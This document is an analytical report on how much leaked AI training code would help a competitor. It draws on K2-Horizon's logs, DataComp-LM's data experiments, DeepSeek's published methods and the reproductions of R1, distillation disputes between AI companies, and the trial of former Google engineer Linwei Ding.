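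K2-Horizon's recovery tools are an example of public code that other teams have to adapt. The team fitted its layout to servers with eight GPUs each, as EleutherAI had. A monitoring program reads the training loss every 30 minutes. If the loss stays above 0.97 for ten steps in a row and exceeds 1.2 in at least one of them, the program restarts the run from an earlier checkpoint. *K2-Horizon* warns that these thresholds fit the range of losses in that run, so anyone who trains a different model has to set them again.

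The logs also show how much engineers had to do by hand. The team rolled its largest model back 40 times during pretraining, not counting ordinary restarts. The deepest rollback discarded 4,217 steps, or about 140 billion tokens. Late in the first phase, the program restarted the run more than 40 times from the same checkpoint, and training got past that point only after a rollback to an earlier one. The team chose not to add a rule preventing such repeated restarts because it wanted them to alert an engineer. Someone reading only the code might mistake the missing rule for a bug.

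The team's freely available report describes another mistake that reading the code would not reveal. To teach its models to work as software agents, the team generated 2.3 million examples of a model solving programming tasks, and in every one the project was in a folder called "/workspace". The trained model kept looking for that folder on machines that didn't have it. On tasks that didn't say where the project was, the pass rate fell by 40%. Anyone who stole the pipeline before the team noticed would have copied the fault too.

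The public record of large-scale training is weakest on post-training. Reinforcement learning on K2-Horizon's largest model took 4.7 days, and the team skipped it for its two mid-sized models. Leading developers don't publish their figures, so outsiders can't tell how far the public code lags behind theirs. Leaked post-training code would probably teach a newcomer more than leaked pretraining code.

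### DataComp-LM: the same training code with different data

The same training code can produce a better or worse model depending on the data. In 2024, Li and colleagues measured the effect of the data by varying it while keeping the model design, training code and hyperparameters fixed at each model size.

Li and colleagues built their benchmark around a pool of 240 trillion tokens from web pages collected before 2023 by Common Crawl, a public archive. Participants can either filter this pool or mix in text from elsewhere. They then train a model at one of five scales, from 412 million to 6.9 billion weights, and score it on 53 tests. A run takes about 26 hours on one Nvidia H100 GPU at the smallest scale and about 7,300 hours at the largest. Li and colleagues ran 416 experiments of their own.

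Li and colleagues found mainly that a small program for judging the quality of text made the biggest difference. At the largest scale, changing only the details of this filter moved scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic and professional knowledge, from 35% to 44%. The best filter was a simple classifier that looked at words and pairs of words. They trained it on about 400,000 documents, half of them examples of good text and half random web pages, and kept the 10% of pages that it scored highest.

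The choice of good examples mattered a lot. The best recipe averaged 41.0 across 22 tests, where 0 means random guessing and 100 means perfect answers. It used instructions and answers written for chatbots, together with popular posts from a Reddit forum where people explain things simply. A mix of Wikipedia, books and linked web pages, modeled on the reference data for GPT-3, scored 37.5. Keeping the top 20% of pages instead of the top 10% lowered the best recipe's score to 38.7. Human judgements of quality were of limited use in finding good training data, so an outsider might need many experiments to arrive at this recipe.

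The new dataset's advantage held in longer runs. With the same code and 280 billion tokens, a 7-billion-weight model scored 48.9 on the 22 tests when trained on the new dataset and 41.9 when trained on FineWeb-Edu, another public dataset. Meta's Llama 2 model of the same size scored 49.2 after 2 trillion tokens. By that measure, the new data cut the computation needed to about a seventh, though Llama 2's lead was slightly larger on the full set of 53 tests. At the average pace that RAND cites, a sevenfold saving equals about 22 months of progress in algorithms.

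That comparison makes the dataset look somewhat better than it is, because Llama 2 was a year old and Meta had used its own training code. The largest model in the experiments also had only 7 billion weights, and the models did worse at code and mathematics than at general language tasks. But the comparison with FineWeb-Edu used the same training code for both datasets, so a thief who stole only the code could easily end up with a much weaker model than the owner's.

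The winning recipe is to train a simple classifier on chatbot instructions and plain-language explanations, then keep the top-scoring tenth of the web. If a company had found this and kept it private, an employee could have passed it on in a chat message, which supports the portable-insight view, at least for data. Because the recipe was published instead, others could build on it at once. Li and colleagues list Olmo 2 and Nvidia's Nemotron-CC dataset among the later work that did.

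The text that such a rule selects is much harder to move than the rule itself. The pool takes up 370 terabytes even when compressed, and it would not be in a code repository. A thief with the rule could rebuild the dataset from Common Crawl, which is free, but would need the machines to do it. The thief could not use the rule to rebuild data that a developer bought or paid experts to write.

### When a data rule doesn't transfer

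A data mix that works for one developer can make another's model worse. Li and colleagues tested the proportions from the first Llama by adding Wikipedia, books and similar sources to filtered web text. The additions helped when the web text was poor, raising the score of one older dataset by 2.2 points, but they lowered the score of the researchers' own well-filtered text by 1.2 points. Anyone who copied Llama's proportions without its filter could not know whether they would help.

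In 2026 the K2 team compared three data mixes for its new models, and the mix that did best in small models was predicted to do worst in a larger one. One mix leaned toward web text, one toward mathematics and one toward question-and-answer examples. In training runs with 1.5-billion-weight models, the question-and-answer mix had the highest average score on 13 tests, 40.5, and the web mix had the lowest, 36.6. The team then used small runs to predict how each mix would do at 31 billion weights. The web mix had the highest predicted score, 57.4, and the question-and-answer mix had the lowest, 55.1. The team's explanation is that mathematics and question-and-answer data help small models quickly and then stop helping, while larger models keep gaining from web text.

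The team trained its production models on a version of the web mix, so nobody has tested the predicted order at full size. If the prediction is right, someone who stole the final proportions and used them for a 1.5-billion-weight model would have picked the worst of the three mixes. Li and colleagues found that data methods ranked much the same at different model sizes, but they mostly compared filters for web text, and their largest models had only 7 billion weights. It may be hard to tell from a leaked data rule which model sizes it works for.

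How the data was mixed also mattered less than how varied it was. *K2-Horizon* reports a predicted difference of about two points between the best and worst mix, and credits the largest gains to new and diverse data, most of it synthetic. Open-weight models such as Qwen3-32B and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b generated about 10 trillion of the team's pretraining tokens by writing solutions, dialogues and programming tasks. The prompts for this are short and now public, but running them takes a great many GPUs, so anyone who stole a data pipeline like this would still have to pay for the same computing.

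### How far open models trail closed ones

Researchers usually measure the gap between open and closed models by how many months ago the best closed models reached the scores that open-weight models reach now. In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the gap had averaged four months since January, or 8 points on its index of overall ability, which is about the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives an earlier estimate of three months, from October 2025.

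How far open-weight models lag depends on the model and the test. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) put Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind on December 3 and Amazon's Ergo 177 days behind. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry) found that the best open-weight model, GLM-5.3, was six to seven months behind on cybersecurity tasks. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a gap of four to six months on tests with public questions and eight to ten months on tests with private ones. Developers may train on material that resembles public questions, so the longer figure is probably more accurate.

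Fully open models are a separate group. *K2-Horizon* compares its largest model with four open-weight models and three closed ones in a table where higher scores are better.

| Test | K2-Horizon, fully open | Best of four open-weight models | Best of three closed models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 (command-line work) | 70.2 | 77.9 | 80.9 |
| Toolathlon-Verified (multi-step jobs with software tools) | 65.3 | 59.9 | 71.6 |
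| SWE-bench Pro (software engineering) | 42.6 | 46.7 | 48.8 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 32.0 | 41.1 | 41.3 |
| CritPt (research-level physics) | 8.6 | 20.9 | 22.9 |

The fully open model scores close to the others on practical computer work and well below them on hard science. It still beat Nemotron 3 Ultra, a larger model from a much richer company, on all five tests. The closed models in the comparison were OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna and Terra and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5. The comparison omits Anthropic's Fable 5, which the team used as a reference elsewhere in the report, so the gap to the best closed models is larger than the table suggests.

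### Why the gap is not the value of private code

Developers of open-weight models also keep much of their training code private, so a four-month gap between open-weight and closed models is mostly a gap between two groups with private code. It is therefore a poor estimate of the time that a leak would save. Even a comparison with a fully open model reflects several differences at once.

One of them is computing power. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5 with 5.8 × 10²⁴ calculations and OpenAI trained GPT-5 with 6.6 × 10²⁵, about eleven times as many. Epoch AI rates the GPT-5 figure as speculative. If the lead comes from computing power, a competitor could not close it by stealing the code.

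More computation doesn't guarantee a lead, either. Epoch AI's estimate of the computation used for xAI's Grok 4, also speculative, is about 86 times the figure for Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, yet the two models score about the same on Epoch's index. Moonshot released Kimi K2.5 six and a half months after Grok 4 and could draw on what the field had learned by then. The gap in months doesn't reliably show how efficient each company's methods are.

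Distillation from other companies' models also makes the performance gap understate the difference in methods. The K2 team used Kimi K3 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash to write tasks and example solutions for post-training, and reports that this improved its model. Some of K2-Horizon's score therefore depends on models whose developers have not released all of their training code. Staff and release dates also affect the gap. A closed company may test a finished model for months before selling it, which hides part of its lead.

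Comparing models of similar size removes one of these differences. K2-Horizon's 32-billion-weight model scored 62.6 on Terminal-Bench 2.1, while Alibaba's open-weight Qwen3.8, with 27 billion weights, scored 79.8. Alibaba may know something about training that the K2 team doesn't. It may also have had better data, stronger models to learn from or more computing power for post-training. To find out which of these mattered, someone would have to change one at a time, as Li and colleagues did with data. No one has done that with a leading developer's private code.

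## DeepSeek: a leading developer that published its methods and some of its infrastructure code

DeepSeek, a Chinese company that grew out of the hedge fund High-Flyer, is closer to the leading developers than the groups behind the fully open models are. In April 2026 it estimated that its V4-Pro model was about three to six months behind the best closed models. Since late 2024 it has published its model weights, long reports on its methods and some of the code it runs in production, but not its training framework or its data. No other leading developer has come closer to voluntarily leaking its own work, though DeepSeek chose what to release and tidied it first.

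### What DeepSeek published

In December 2024, DeepSeek released V3, a mixture-of-experts model with 671 billion weights, of which it uses 37 billion on each token. In the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), the company gave the model's dimensions, the batch size, the learning rate at each stage of the run and how it divided the work across 2,048 GPUs. It wrote much less about the data. It reported training on 14.8 trillion tokens, with a larger share of mathematics and code than before, but did not list the sources.

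DeepSeek also described fixes that other companies might have kept to themselves. It did most of its matrix multiplication with 8-bit numbers, which in theory doubles the speed compared with the usual 16 bits. But its chips, Nvidia's H800s, kept only about 14 bits of precision while adding up the products, and in one test the error reached nearly 2%. DeepSeek fixed this by moving the running total to a 32-bit register after every 128 elements. It also gave each small group of numbers its own scaling factor, so that an extreme value couldn't distort numbers outside its group. Nvidia had already announced that its next chips would support similar scaling in hardware, so this part of the method would be useful only for a short time.

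DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model built on V3, on January 20, 2025, and described its performance as on par with OpenAI's o1 (DeepSeek, 2025). The company's first report explained how it trained R1 but left out most of the settings. An expanded version, published in *Nature* that September, added learning rates, data counts and costs.

In the last week of February 2025, DeepSeek released a set of infrastructure libraries, which it called building blocks of its online service. DeepSeek's *open infra index* (2025) describes them.

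| Library | What it does | Where DeepSeek uses it |
|---|---|---|
| FlashMLA | Speeds up attention calculations | Running models |
| DeepEP | Moves data between the GPUs that hold different experts | Training and running |
| DeepGEMM | Multiplies matrices of 8-bit numbers | Training and running |
| DualPipe | Schedules work across groups of layers | Training |
| EPLB | Spreads the load evenly across experts | V3 and R1 |
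| 3FS and smallpond | Store and process data | Preparing data, saving checkpoints, running models |

DeepGEMM's core is only about 300 lines long, and DeepSeek reports that it beats expert-tuned code on most matrix sizes. 3FS is a complete file system that DeepSeek tested on a cluster of 180 servers.

DeepSeek kept publishing after that. DeepSeek (2026) lists five updates to V3 and R1 between March and September 2025, V3.2 in December, and a preview of V4 in April 2026. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) has sections on the training framework and on reinforcement learning over texts of a million tokens. V4 also draws on public work by others, including Muon, an optimizer that outside researchers developed. In September the company released V4.1-Flash, with 552 billion weights and a license that allows commercial use, as Franzen (2026) reported in *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash debuts with $0.003/1M off-peak cached-input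 rate*. In the autumn it released an open-source coding agent.

DeepSeek may publish less in future. In December 2026 it adopted a policy of rating new models for the risk of cyberattacks, chemical and biological threats, manipulation of people, and loss of human control. It will not release the weights of a model it rates too dangerous, according to Kommersant's *DeepSeek ограничит выпуск ИИ-моделей с открытым кодом*. The policy is about misuse of finished models, so it does not necessarily stop DeepSeek from publishing its training methods.

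### How DualPipe and DeepEP work

DualPipe reduces the time that GPUs spend waiting. In pipeline parallelism, each group of GPUs passes its results to the group that holds the next layers. The last group has nothing to do until the first results arrive, and the first group later waits for corrections to come back. DualPipe feeds data in from both ends at once, so a group near the end of the line for one stream is near the start for the other. Each group must therefore hold two sets of layers. DualPipe also lets the GPUs calculate for one stream while they exchange data for the other. This mattered because the way V3 was split across GPUs required about as much time for communication as for calculation.

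DeepSeek's report gives formulas for how long GPUs sit idle. F is the time for a forward pass, in which the model makes its predictions, and B is the time for the backward pass, which computes the corrections. W is the part of B spent on the weights, and F&B is the time the two passes take when they overlap. With P groups of GPUs, the idle time is (P − 1)(F + B) for the standard method and (P/2 − 1)(F&B + B − 3W) for DualPipe.

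V3 used 16 groups. If F is 1, B is 2, W is 1 and overlapping saves nothing, F&B is 3. The standard method then wastes 45 units of time, DualPipe wastes 14, and ZeroBubble, a published method that DualPipe builds on, wastes 15. On these assumptions, ZeroBubble already achieved most of the reduction in waiting, and DeepSeek's own contribution was mainly to run communication at the same time as computation.

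DeepEP handles the traffic between experts. Each of V3's mixture-of-experts layers has 256 experts, spread over 64 GPUs in eight servers, and each token goes to eight of them. Links inside a server carry 160 gigabytes a second and links between servers carry 50, so DeepSeek limited each token to experts on at most four servers. The software sends one copy of the token to each of those servers, where the receiving GPU forwards it to the experts over the faster internal links. Twenty of the 132 processing units on each chip handle only this traffic.

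Any developer of a similar model can use the idea of sending data across the slow link once and then forwarding it. The limit of four servers suits DeepSeek's chips and network, and a developer with faster links would probably choose another number. They couldn't simply change the limit in a finished model, because V3 learned which experts to use under it. The model, like the code around it, is therefore partly tied to DeepSeek's hardware.

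### Why DeepSeek kept its inference engine

In April 2025 DeepSeek explained why it would not release its whole inference engine. The engine began as a copy of vLLM, a public program that runs finished models for users. DeepSeek had modified it heavily for its own models for more than a year, which made it hard to extend to other uses. The engine was also "tightly coupled" with internal infrastructure, including the tools that manage the company's cluster, so outsiders could not use it without significant changes. DeepSeek, which described itself as a small research team, also lacked the people to maintain a large public project. It decided to release reusable parts as separate libraries and contribute its improvements to existing public programs.

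This is first-hand evidence that internal code is hard to reuse, from engineers who knew the code and had already released a lot of other software. But not all of their reasons apply to a thief. A thief has no public project to maintain, and one who wants to run a model like DeepSeek's would benefit from code written for that purpose. The dependence on cluster tools would still cause trouble. A commenter in *DeepSeek-R1: does it conform to OSAID?*, a thread on the Open Source Initiative's forum, had heard the same from other groups, and thought that teams who work in private and release only at the end always struggle to make their code useful to others.

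The note is about running models, not training them, and DeepSeek has not explained why it keeps its training framework, HAI-LLM, private. Training and inference software now overlap more, though, because reinforcement learning includes running the model to produce answers. DeepSeek's R1 team used vLLM for this, with extra copies of the busiest experts to balance the load. Leaked reinforcement learning code would therefore probably have some of the same problems as the inference engine.

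DeepSeek's published descriptions helped public programs even without its engine. A commenter in the online discussion *The path to open-sourcing the DeepSeek inference engine* wrote that vLLM ran DeepSeek's models about three times faster after its developers adopted some of the published improvements in March 2025. The commenter measured 5,000 to 12,000 tokens per second in total, while DeepSeek reported 73,700 tokens of input or 14,800 of output per second on each server. This is only weak evidence of how much of DeepSeek's speed advantage came from work it kept private, because the setups differ and DeepSeek's input figure includes text it had already processed and stored.

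### How outsiders reproduced R1's training

R1's training method is simple enough to describe in a few steps. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, began with a version called R1-Zero, which learned by reinforcement learning alone, without any worked examples. The model wrote 16 answers to each question, and a program checked whether each one was correct and in the right format. An algorithm called GRPO then scored each answer against the others for the same question:

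Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of r) / (standard deviation of r)

Here rᵢ is the reward for answer i, and r stands for all 16 rewards. Training makes answers with positive scores more likely and those with negative scores less likely. An older algorithm, PPO, needs a second model about as large as the first to judge the answers. GRPO, which DeepSeek had published in 2024, doesn't. In 10,400 training steps, R1-Zero's score on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition for high school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

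Outsiders had a small version working in four days. On January 24, 2025, Jiayi Pan, a doctoral student at Berkeley, announced TinyZero, which applied DeepSeek's method to Countdown, a puzzle in which players combine given numbers with arithmetic to reach a target. The smallest model, with half a billion weights, only guessed. From about 1.5 billion weights upward, the models learned to try a solution, check it and revise it. Pan said anyone could repeat the experiment for less than $30. TinyZero showed that the main idea worked on other developers' models, but it covered only one number puzzle, which is much narrower than general reasoning.

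A much closer test came about eight weeks after R1, when researchers at ByteDance and Tsinghua University published DAPO, a complete training system with its code and 17,000 mathematics problems. They started from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 model with 32 billion weights, on which DeepSeek had also tried its method. DAPO scored 50% on AIME 2024 after about half as many training steps as DeepSeek's version, which scored 47%. The competition has only 30 questions, so the difference is about one question.

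The DAPO team's first attempt is better evidence about how much unpublished details matter. Using plain GRPO, the team reached only 30% and complained that DeepSeek's report hid key details. Several changes made up the difference. The largest gain, eight points, came from replacing questions for which the model's answers were all right or all wrong. On those questions every answer's reward equals the average, so every score is zero and the model learns nothing.

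The DAPO team also changed the clip ratio, which limits how far one update can shift a token's probability. They raised the upper limit from 0.2 to 0.28 and gained two points. DeepSeek had used 10. In the expanded report, Guo and colleagues call this setting crucial, because a low value cuts off the training signal from many tokens and a high one can make training unstable. They also found that PPO did much worse than GRPO when one of its settings was 0.95, the value most public programs use, and nearly as well when it was 1.0.

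The portable-insight view is about one-line secrets like these. Anyone who stole DeepSeek's configuration files in January 2025 would have had the clip ratio at once, and perhaps whatever explained the rest of the missing 17 points. But another team matched the result within about eight weeks, so the theft would have saved that team at most about eight weeks on this part of the work. ByteDance is a strong developer with its own reinforcement learning software, and a weaker team might have needed much longer.

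TinyZero and DAPO did not come close to reproducing the full R1, since they used small base models from Alibaba and covered only puzzles or mathematics. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero on 512 H800 GPUs for about 198 hours, with software that moved several very large models in and out of GPU memory. It then trained R1 in several further stages, using about 800,000 worked examples and separate models that judged helpfulness and safety. DeepSeek described this pipeline but did not publish its code or data. Outsiders could download V3's base model, but they still needed the GPUs and had to write much of the software. About a week after the release, Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, started a project called Open-R1 to rebuild the missing parts, and used R1 to write many of the examples.

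### What the $5.6 million figure covers

DeepSeek's low reported costs drew as much attention as its methods. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* says that training V3 took 2.788 million GPU hours, or $5.576 million at an assumed rental price of $2 per GPU hour. Pretraining accounts for nearly all of this. The total excludes earlier research and experiments with different designs, algorithms and data.

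*LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) provides an outside check on the 2.8 million GPU hours DeepSeek reported for V3. Its general formulas for training cost predict about 2.5 million hours for a similar model. The predicted cost, $2.9 million, is lower than DeepSeek's because the formulas assume cheaper computation. The reported hours are therefore believable, and V3 needed about as much computation as known scaling rules predict.

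SemiAnalysis, an outside firm that studies the chip industry, estimated in January 2025 that DeepSeek had spent well over $500 million on hardware. That estimate covers the purchase of equipment that also served other models, experiments and users, while DeepSeek's figure covers only the rent for 2,048 GPUs for about 57 days. If the equipment lasted four years, $500 million would come to about $125 million a year, or 22 times the cost of V3's final run. Even a company known for cheap training seems to have spent most of its computing budget on things other than the final run.

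R1's low cost figure also covers only part of the total. Guo and colleagues report $294,000 for its reinforcement learning and for generating the worked examples. This excludes the cost of V3, which R1 started from, and of earlier experiments on a model with 30 billion weights.

The excluded costs matter because a leak could replace some of the research but none of the final training run. Someone with a complete copy of DeepSeek's code would still have to pay about $5.6 million to train V3, plus the cost of adapting the code to another cluster. The saving would come from skipping experiments, and nobody outside DeepSeek knows how much those cost. For OPT-175B, such additional costs roughly doubled Meta's bill. DeepSeek's ratio could be much higher, since it developed new methods while Meta was copying a known model. DeepSeek's reports already give competitors many of the experiments' results,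 which reduces what its code would add. The company's plans still require a lot of money, and Bloomberg's *DeepSeek Drops Enhanced Coding Agent With Aim to Rival Anthropic* (2026) put its latest fundraising at about $15 billion.

### Distillation: learning from a rival without its code

A developer can also learn from a competitor's finished model by distillation, which means training its own model on that model's answers to many questions. It doesn't need the competitor's code, the same hardware, or knowledge of how the competitor trained the model.

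DeepSeek trained six smaller models from Alibaba and Meta on about 800,000 examples, most of them R1-style reasoning. The examples average about 5,400 tokens, so the set totals around 4.3 billion tokens, about 1/3,400 of the text in V3's pretraining. Alibaba's 32-billion-weight model scored 72.6% on AIME 2024 after this training, compared with 47% when DeepSeek used reinforcement learning on a model of the same size. At that size, training on a stronger model's answers worked much better than repeating the method that had produced the stronger model.

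In February 2026 three American companies accused Chinese developers of doing this to their models without permission, according to Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data*. Anthropic said DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax were behind the 24,000 fraudulent accounts and 16 million exchanges already mentioned. It attributed only about 150,000 of the exchanges to DeepSeek and most of the rest to MiniMax. OpenAI told a US House committee that DeepSeek was trying to "free-ride" on American work, and that Chinese companies were reaching its models through resellers. Google reported one campaign of more than 100,000 prompts that aimed to copy Gemini's reasoning in languages other than English.

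Some of the accused companies' prompts asked Claude to write out, step by step, the reasoning behind an answer it had already given, which suggests they wanted that reasoning. R1 shows users its full reasoning, but several American companies hide or shorten their models' reasoning, which makes the models harder to distill. Anthropic said it had traced accounts to specific researchers by examining the data attached to their requests. That is stronger evidence than similar answers alone, but outsiders have to rely on Anthropic's account.

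Computer Weekly's article includes no reply from the Chinese companies. It reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google face accusations of their own over training on other people's work, and that Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a case about pirated books. None of the three answered the magazine's question about how DeepSeek's conduct differed from theirs.

DeepSeek had given a narrower answer to earlier suspicions about OpenAI's models. In the expanded R1 report, Guo and colleagues write that V3's pretraining data consisted of ordinary web pages and e-books. They say some of those pages contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, so V3 may have learned from them indirectly, but the team did not deliberately add such text. This statement covers only pretraining, not the exchanges that Anthropic later described. For V4, DeepSeek trained more than ten specialized models of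 its own and then taught a single model to copy them, according to The Decoder's *As agentic AI pushes rivals to raise prices and cap usage*. In the V4 report, DeepSeek doesn't confirm copying from competitors.

American developers also train models on DeepSeek's outputs. Brand and Lambert (2026), in *Latest open artifacts (#25)*, give Nvidia's Nemotron models as an example. DeepSeek's license permits this, whereas Anthropic's terms of service forbid what Anthropic accuses the three companies of doing.

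For a company that wants to catch up, distillation is a strong alternative to stealing post-training code. It is cheap, works on any hardware, and uses answers from the current model, while copied code starts to go out of date immediately. But the company needs a capable base model of its own, the owner of the copied model can detect and block its accounts, and the answers don't reveal how to train the next model. A leak would therefore be worth most to a developer that wants to overtake the company it copies from, and the useful parts would be pretraining methods and unpublished experiments.

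## Google's computing infrastructure: the conviction of Linwei Ding

Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google, copied more than 1,200 internal documents without permission while he was looking for work in China and later preparing to start a company there. In January 2026 a jury in San Francisco convicted him of stealing trade secrets. The secrets were more about the computers Google uses to train its models, and the software that runs those computers, than about the training itself.

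### What Ding copied

Google hired Ding in 2019 to work on the software for its supercomputing data centers, including programs that make GPUs run efficiently. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2025), he uploaded confidential material to a personal Google Cloud account from May 21, 2022 to May 2, 2023. He pasted text and screenshots from Google's internal network into the notes app on his work laptop, turned the notes into PDFs and uploaded those. According to The Wire China, a news site about Chinese business, a member of Google's security team testified at the trial that this process removed details the company's monitoring software relied on, such as who had written a document.

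Prosecutors put the total at 1,255 documents and about 14,000 pages, according to Courthouse News' *Former Google engineer convicted of stealing AI trade secrets for Chinese companies*. The case depended on 105 of these documents, which prosecutors said contained trade secrets. Ding had uploaded 55 of the 105 by July 2022. The indictment sorts the secrets into seven categories, three of which concern the Tensor Processing Unit (TPU), an AI chip that Google designs.

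| Category | What the documents describe | Hardware they concern |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Instruction sets and internal specifications of the TPU's main parts | Google's own chips |
| 2 | Design, performance and operation of TPU chips, machines and systems | Google's own chips |
| 3 | Software that manages each TPU, moves data between TPUs and assigns groups of them to jobs | Google's own chips |
| 4 | Design, performance and operation of GPU machines and systems | Purchased GPUs in servers Google designed |
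| 5 | Software that moves data between GPUs and assigns groups of them to jobs | Purchased GPUs in servers Google designed |
| 6 | Specifications for a chip on the SmartNIC, a network card | Google's own card |
| 7 | Networking software for the SmartNIC | Google's own card |

The seven categories don't include a training recipe, model definition, hyperparameters or data mix. Most of the software categories consist of design documents, which explain how a program works but aren't code that can be run. Prosecutors brought no charges over the other 1,150 documents, and the public knows much less about those.

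### What the software does in a training run

Google's cluster management system, the top layer of its software, assigns jobs to machines. For a large training run, it should pick chips with fast links between them.

Another layer carries data between chips. TPUs send it over a link built into the chip, which Google calls the inter-chip interconnect. GPU servers communicate over a network, and Google's SmartNIC relieves each server's main processor of networking work. The lowest layer manages the memory and processing units inside a single chip.

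This software has little effect on what a model learns. With the same data and settings, a badly managed cluster should produce much the same model, only later and at a higher cost. If Meta's OPT-175B run had wasted as little time as ByteDance's later job, it would have needed about 40% to 45% less machine time. At the pace RAND cites, the field's algorithmic progress takes six or seven months to produce a saving that large. Better cluster software could not have saved Meta all of that time, because some of it was lost to unstable training.

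### How much would work on other machines

The software layers for TPUs depend on the chip's instructions and built-in links, so a company without TPUs cannot run the software. It could rent TPUs through Google Cloud, but Google already manages those.

The GPU documents should be easier to use elsewhere, because Google buys its GPUs from a company that also sells them to its competitors. But Google puts them in servers of its own design and connects them with its own system, so a company with standard servers would have to redo whatever depends on that layout. The SmartNIC software needs a card with Google's chip on it, so a thief would have to get a similar chip made or rewrite the software for a card that is on sale.

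Documents are less tied to particular machines than code is. A design document can record why engineers split the work in a certain way, and a reader can apply that reasoning to different chips. The TPU specifications might be worth more to a company that designs chips than to one that trains models. Chinese companies are increasingly turning to domestic chips because American rules limit their access to advanced GPUs, according to Business Today's *Ex-Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology for Chinese startup* (2026).

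A recruiter in China told Ding that a prospective employer's technical staff saw Google's systems as mostly self-built and highly integrated, and doubted that people who had worked on them would adapt well elsewhere. The lock-in view is the same argument applied to code. The recruiter's comment is a single piece of interview feedback, though, and another company turned Ding down because he had too little experience in GPU development.

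### What Ding promised in China

In June 2022 the head of Rongshu, a startup in Beijing, offered Ding a job as chief technology officer at 100,000 yuan a month, then about $14,800. That August he asked Ding to tell Rongshu's software team about Google's internal document library. Ding suggested waiting until he returned to China. He wrote that the documents were confidential, but that knowledge was not confidential once a person had left the job.

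After ChatGPT's release, the two men planned to buy a large number of Nvidia chips and build a supercomputer that could train a large language model. They sought $5 million to $8 million from investors. In April 2023 they met IDG Capital, Sequoia Capital China and Sinovation Ventures, none of which invested. Sinovation accepted that there was demand but wanted more detail on how the system would work. Prosecutors told the jury that Ding uploaded more Google documents when investors asked for technical details, according to Bloomberg Government's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer's Intent* (2026).

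Ding left Rongshu that month and by the end of May had founded his own company, Shanghai Zhisuan Technology, which proposed to build a cluster management system for training large models. He entered it in MiraclePlus, a Chinese program that funds and trains startups, and presented it to investors in Beijing in November 2023. On one slide, he claimed to be one of fewer than ten people in the world who could build a computing platform with tens of thousands of chips. According to a company document about Google's platform, "we just need to replicate and upgrade it" and then develop a version suited to conditions in China. He also applied to a government talent program in Shanghai, writing that his product would help bring China's computing infrastructure up to the international level.

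These promises are poor evidence of what the files could do, because Ding was raising money and willing to deceive people to get it. Prosecutors said the product video he sent to MiraclePlus showed technology built by Google. They also said he invented an email address for a Google vice president and gave it as a reference.

### The verdict and the sentence

On January 29, 2026, after three hours of deliberation, the jury found Ding guilty on seven counts of theft of trade secrets and seven of economic espionage, one of each for every category of trade secret. Economic espionage requires that the thief intended or knew that the theft would benefit a foreign government.

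In June, Judge Vince Chhabria refused to overturn the theft convictions, citing "overwhelming evidence" that Ding had meant to benefit himself and Zhisuan (MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding loses bid for acquittal, new US trial*, 2026). In August, Chhabria acquitted Ding of economic espionage. The charged uploads ended in April 2023, but the evidence that Ding wanted to do business with the Chinese government came from September to December of that year. Chhabria wrote that this evidence showed only that Ding wanted to make money from the government (MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge*, 2026). In the same ruling, he called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble" (Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*).

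On September 1, Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison, followed by two years of supervised release. Chhabria thought the standard range of zero to six months did not reflect how serious the conduct was, according to NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?* Ding must also pay more than $189,000 in restitution. Restitution repays a victim's losses, which can include the cost of taking part in an investigation, so it doesn't measure what the technology would have been worth to a rival. The Justice Department is appealing to reinstate the espionage convictions, and Ding is appealing his conviction for theft.

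### What the jury did and did not decide

Ding's lawyers argued that the documents did not legally qualify as trade secrets. They told the jury that more than 160,000 Google employees and contractors could open many of the 105 documents, that some had no confidentiality notice, and that patents had already made some of the information public. The patent argument is a version of the public-knowledge view.

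The two sides' experts also disagreed about what someone could build from the files. Prosecutors said their experts had testified that the documents let Ding "skip huge parts of the design process" for a system that took Google more than ten years and millions of dollars to develop. Steve Novak, an expert for the defense, thought it very implausible that anyone could reproduce the system, or even parts of it, from the 105 documents.

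The jury had to decide which documents were trade secrets and whether Ding had stolen them intending to benefit someone other than Google, so it didn't have to settle that disagreement. A document can be valuable enough to count as a trade secret without containing nearly enough information to rebuild a supercomputer. The verdict establishes that some documents in each category met the legal test, but it doesn't quantify the time or money they would save.

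Jurors also marked on the verdict form which documents they accepted as stolen secrets. Ding's lawyers later wrote that the jury had found only 15 of 112 alleged secrets proven, according to MLex's *Former Google AI engineer files reply in support of new trial* (2026). That would be about two per category. The defense's total doesn't match the 105 documents that prosecutors counted. If the defense's count is roughly right, the jury was much less convinced by most of the documents than its 14 guilty verdicts suggest. The count doesn't show how many documents were useful, because the jury could have rejected a document whose contents were not secret, not valuable, or badly protected by Google.

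The theft law also doesn't require that anyone used the material, though proof of use can matter a great deal in a civil lawsuit such as xAI's against OpenAI. Before the trial, Ding tried to get the espionage charges dismissed, arguing in part that he had never disclosed the secrets to anyone. Chhabria rejected that argument too, according to Courthouse News.

### No sign of a working system

There is no public evidence that Zhisuan, Rongshu or anyone else built a working system from the files. Prosecutors offered no evidence at trial that Ding had sent them to anybody, though he downloaded them from his cloud account to his own laptop in December 2023. His lawyers' sentencing memo cites Chhabria's finding that Ding never used the documents to build a product and appeared unable to get his startup going (MLex's *Ex-Google engineer seeks home confinement in trade secrets case* (2026)).

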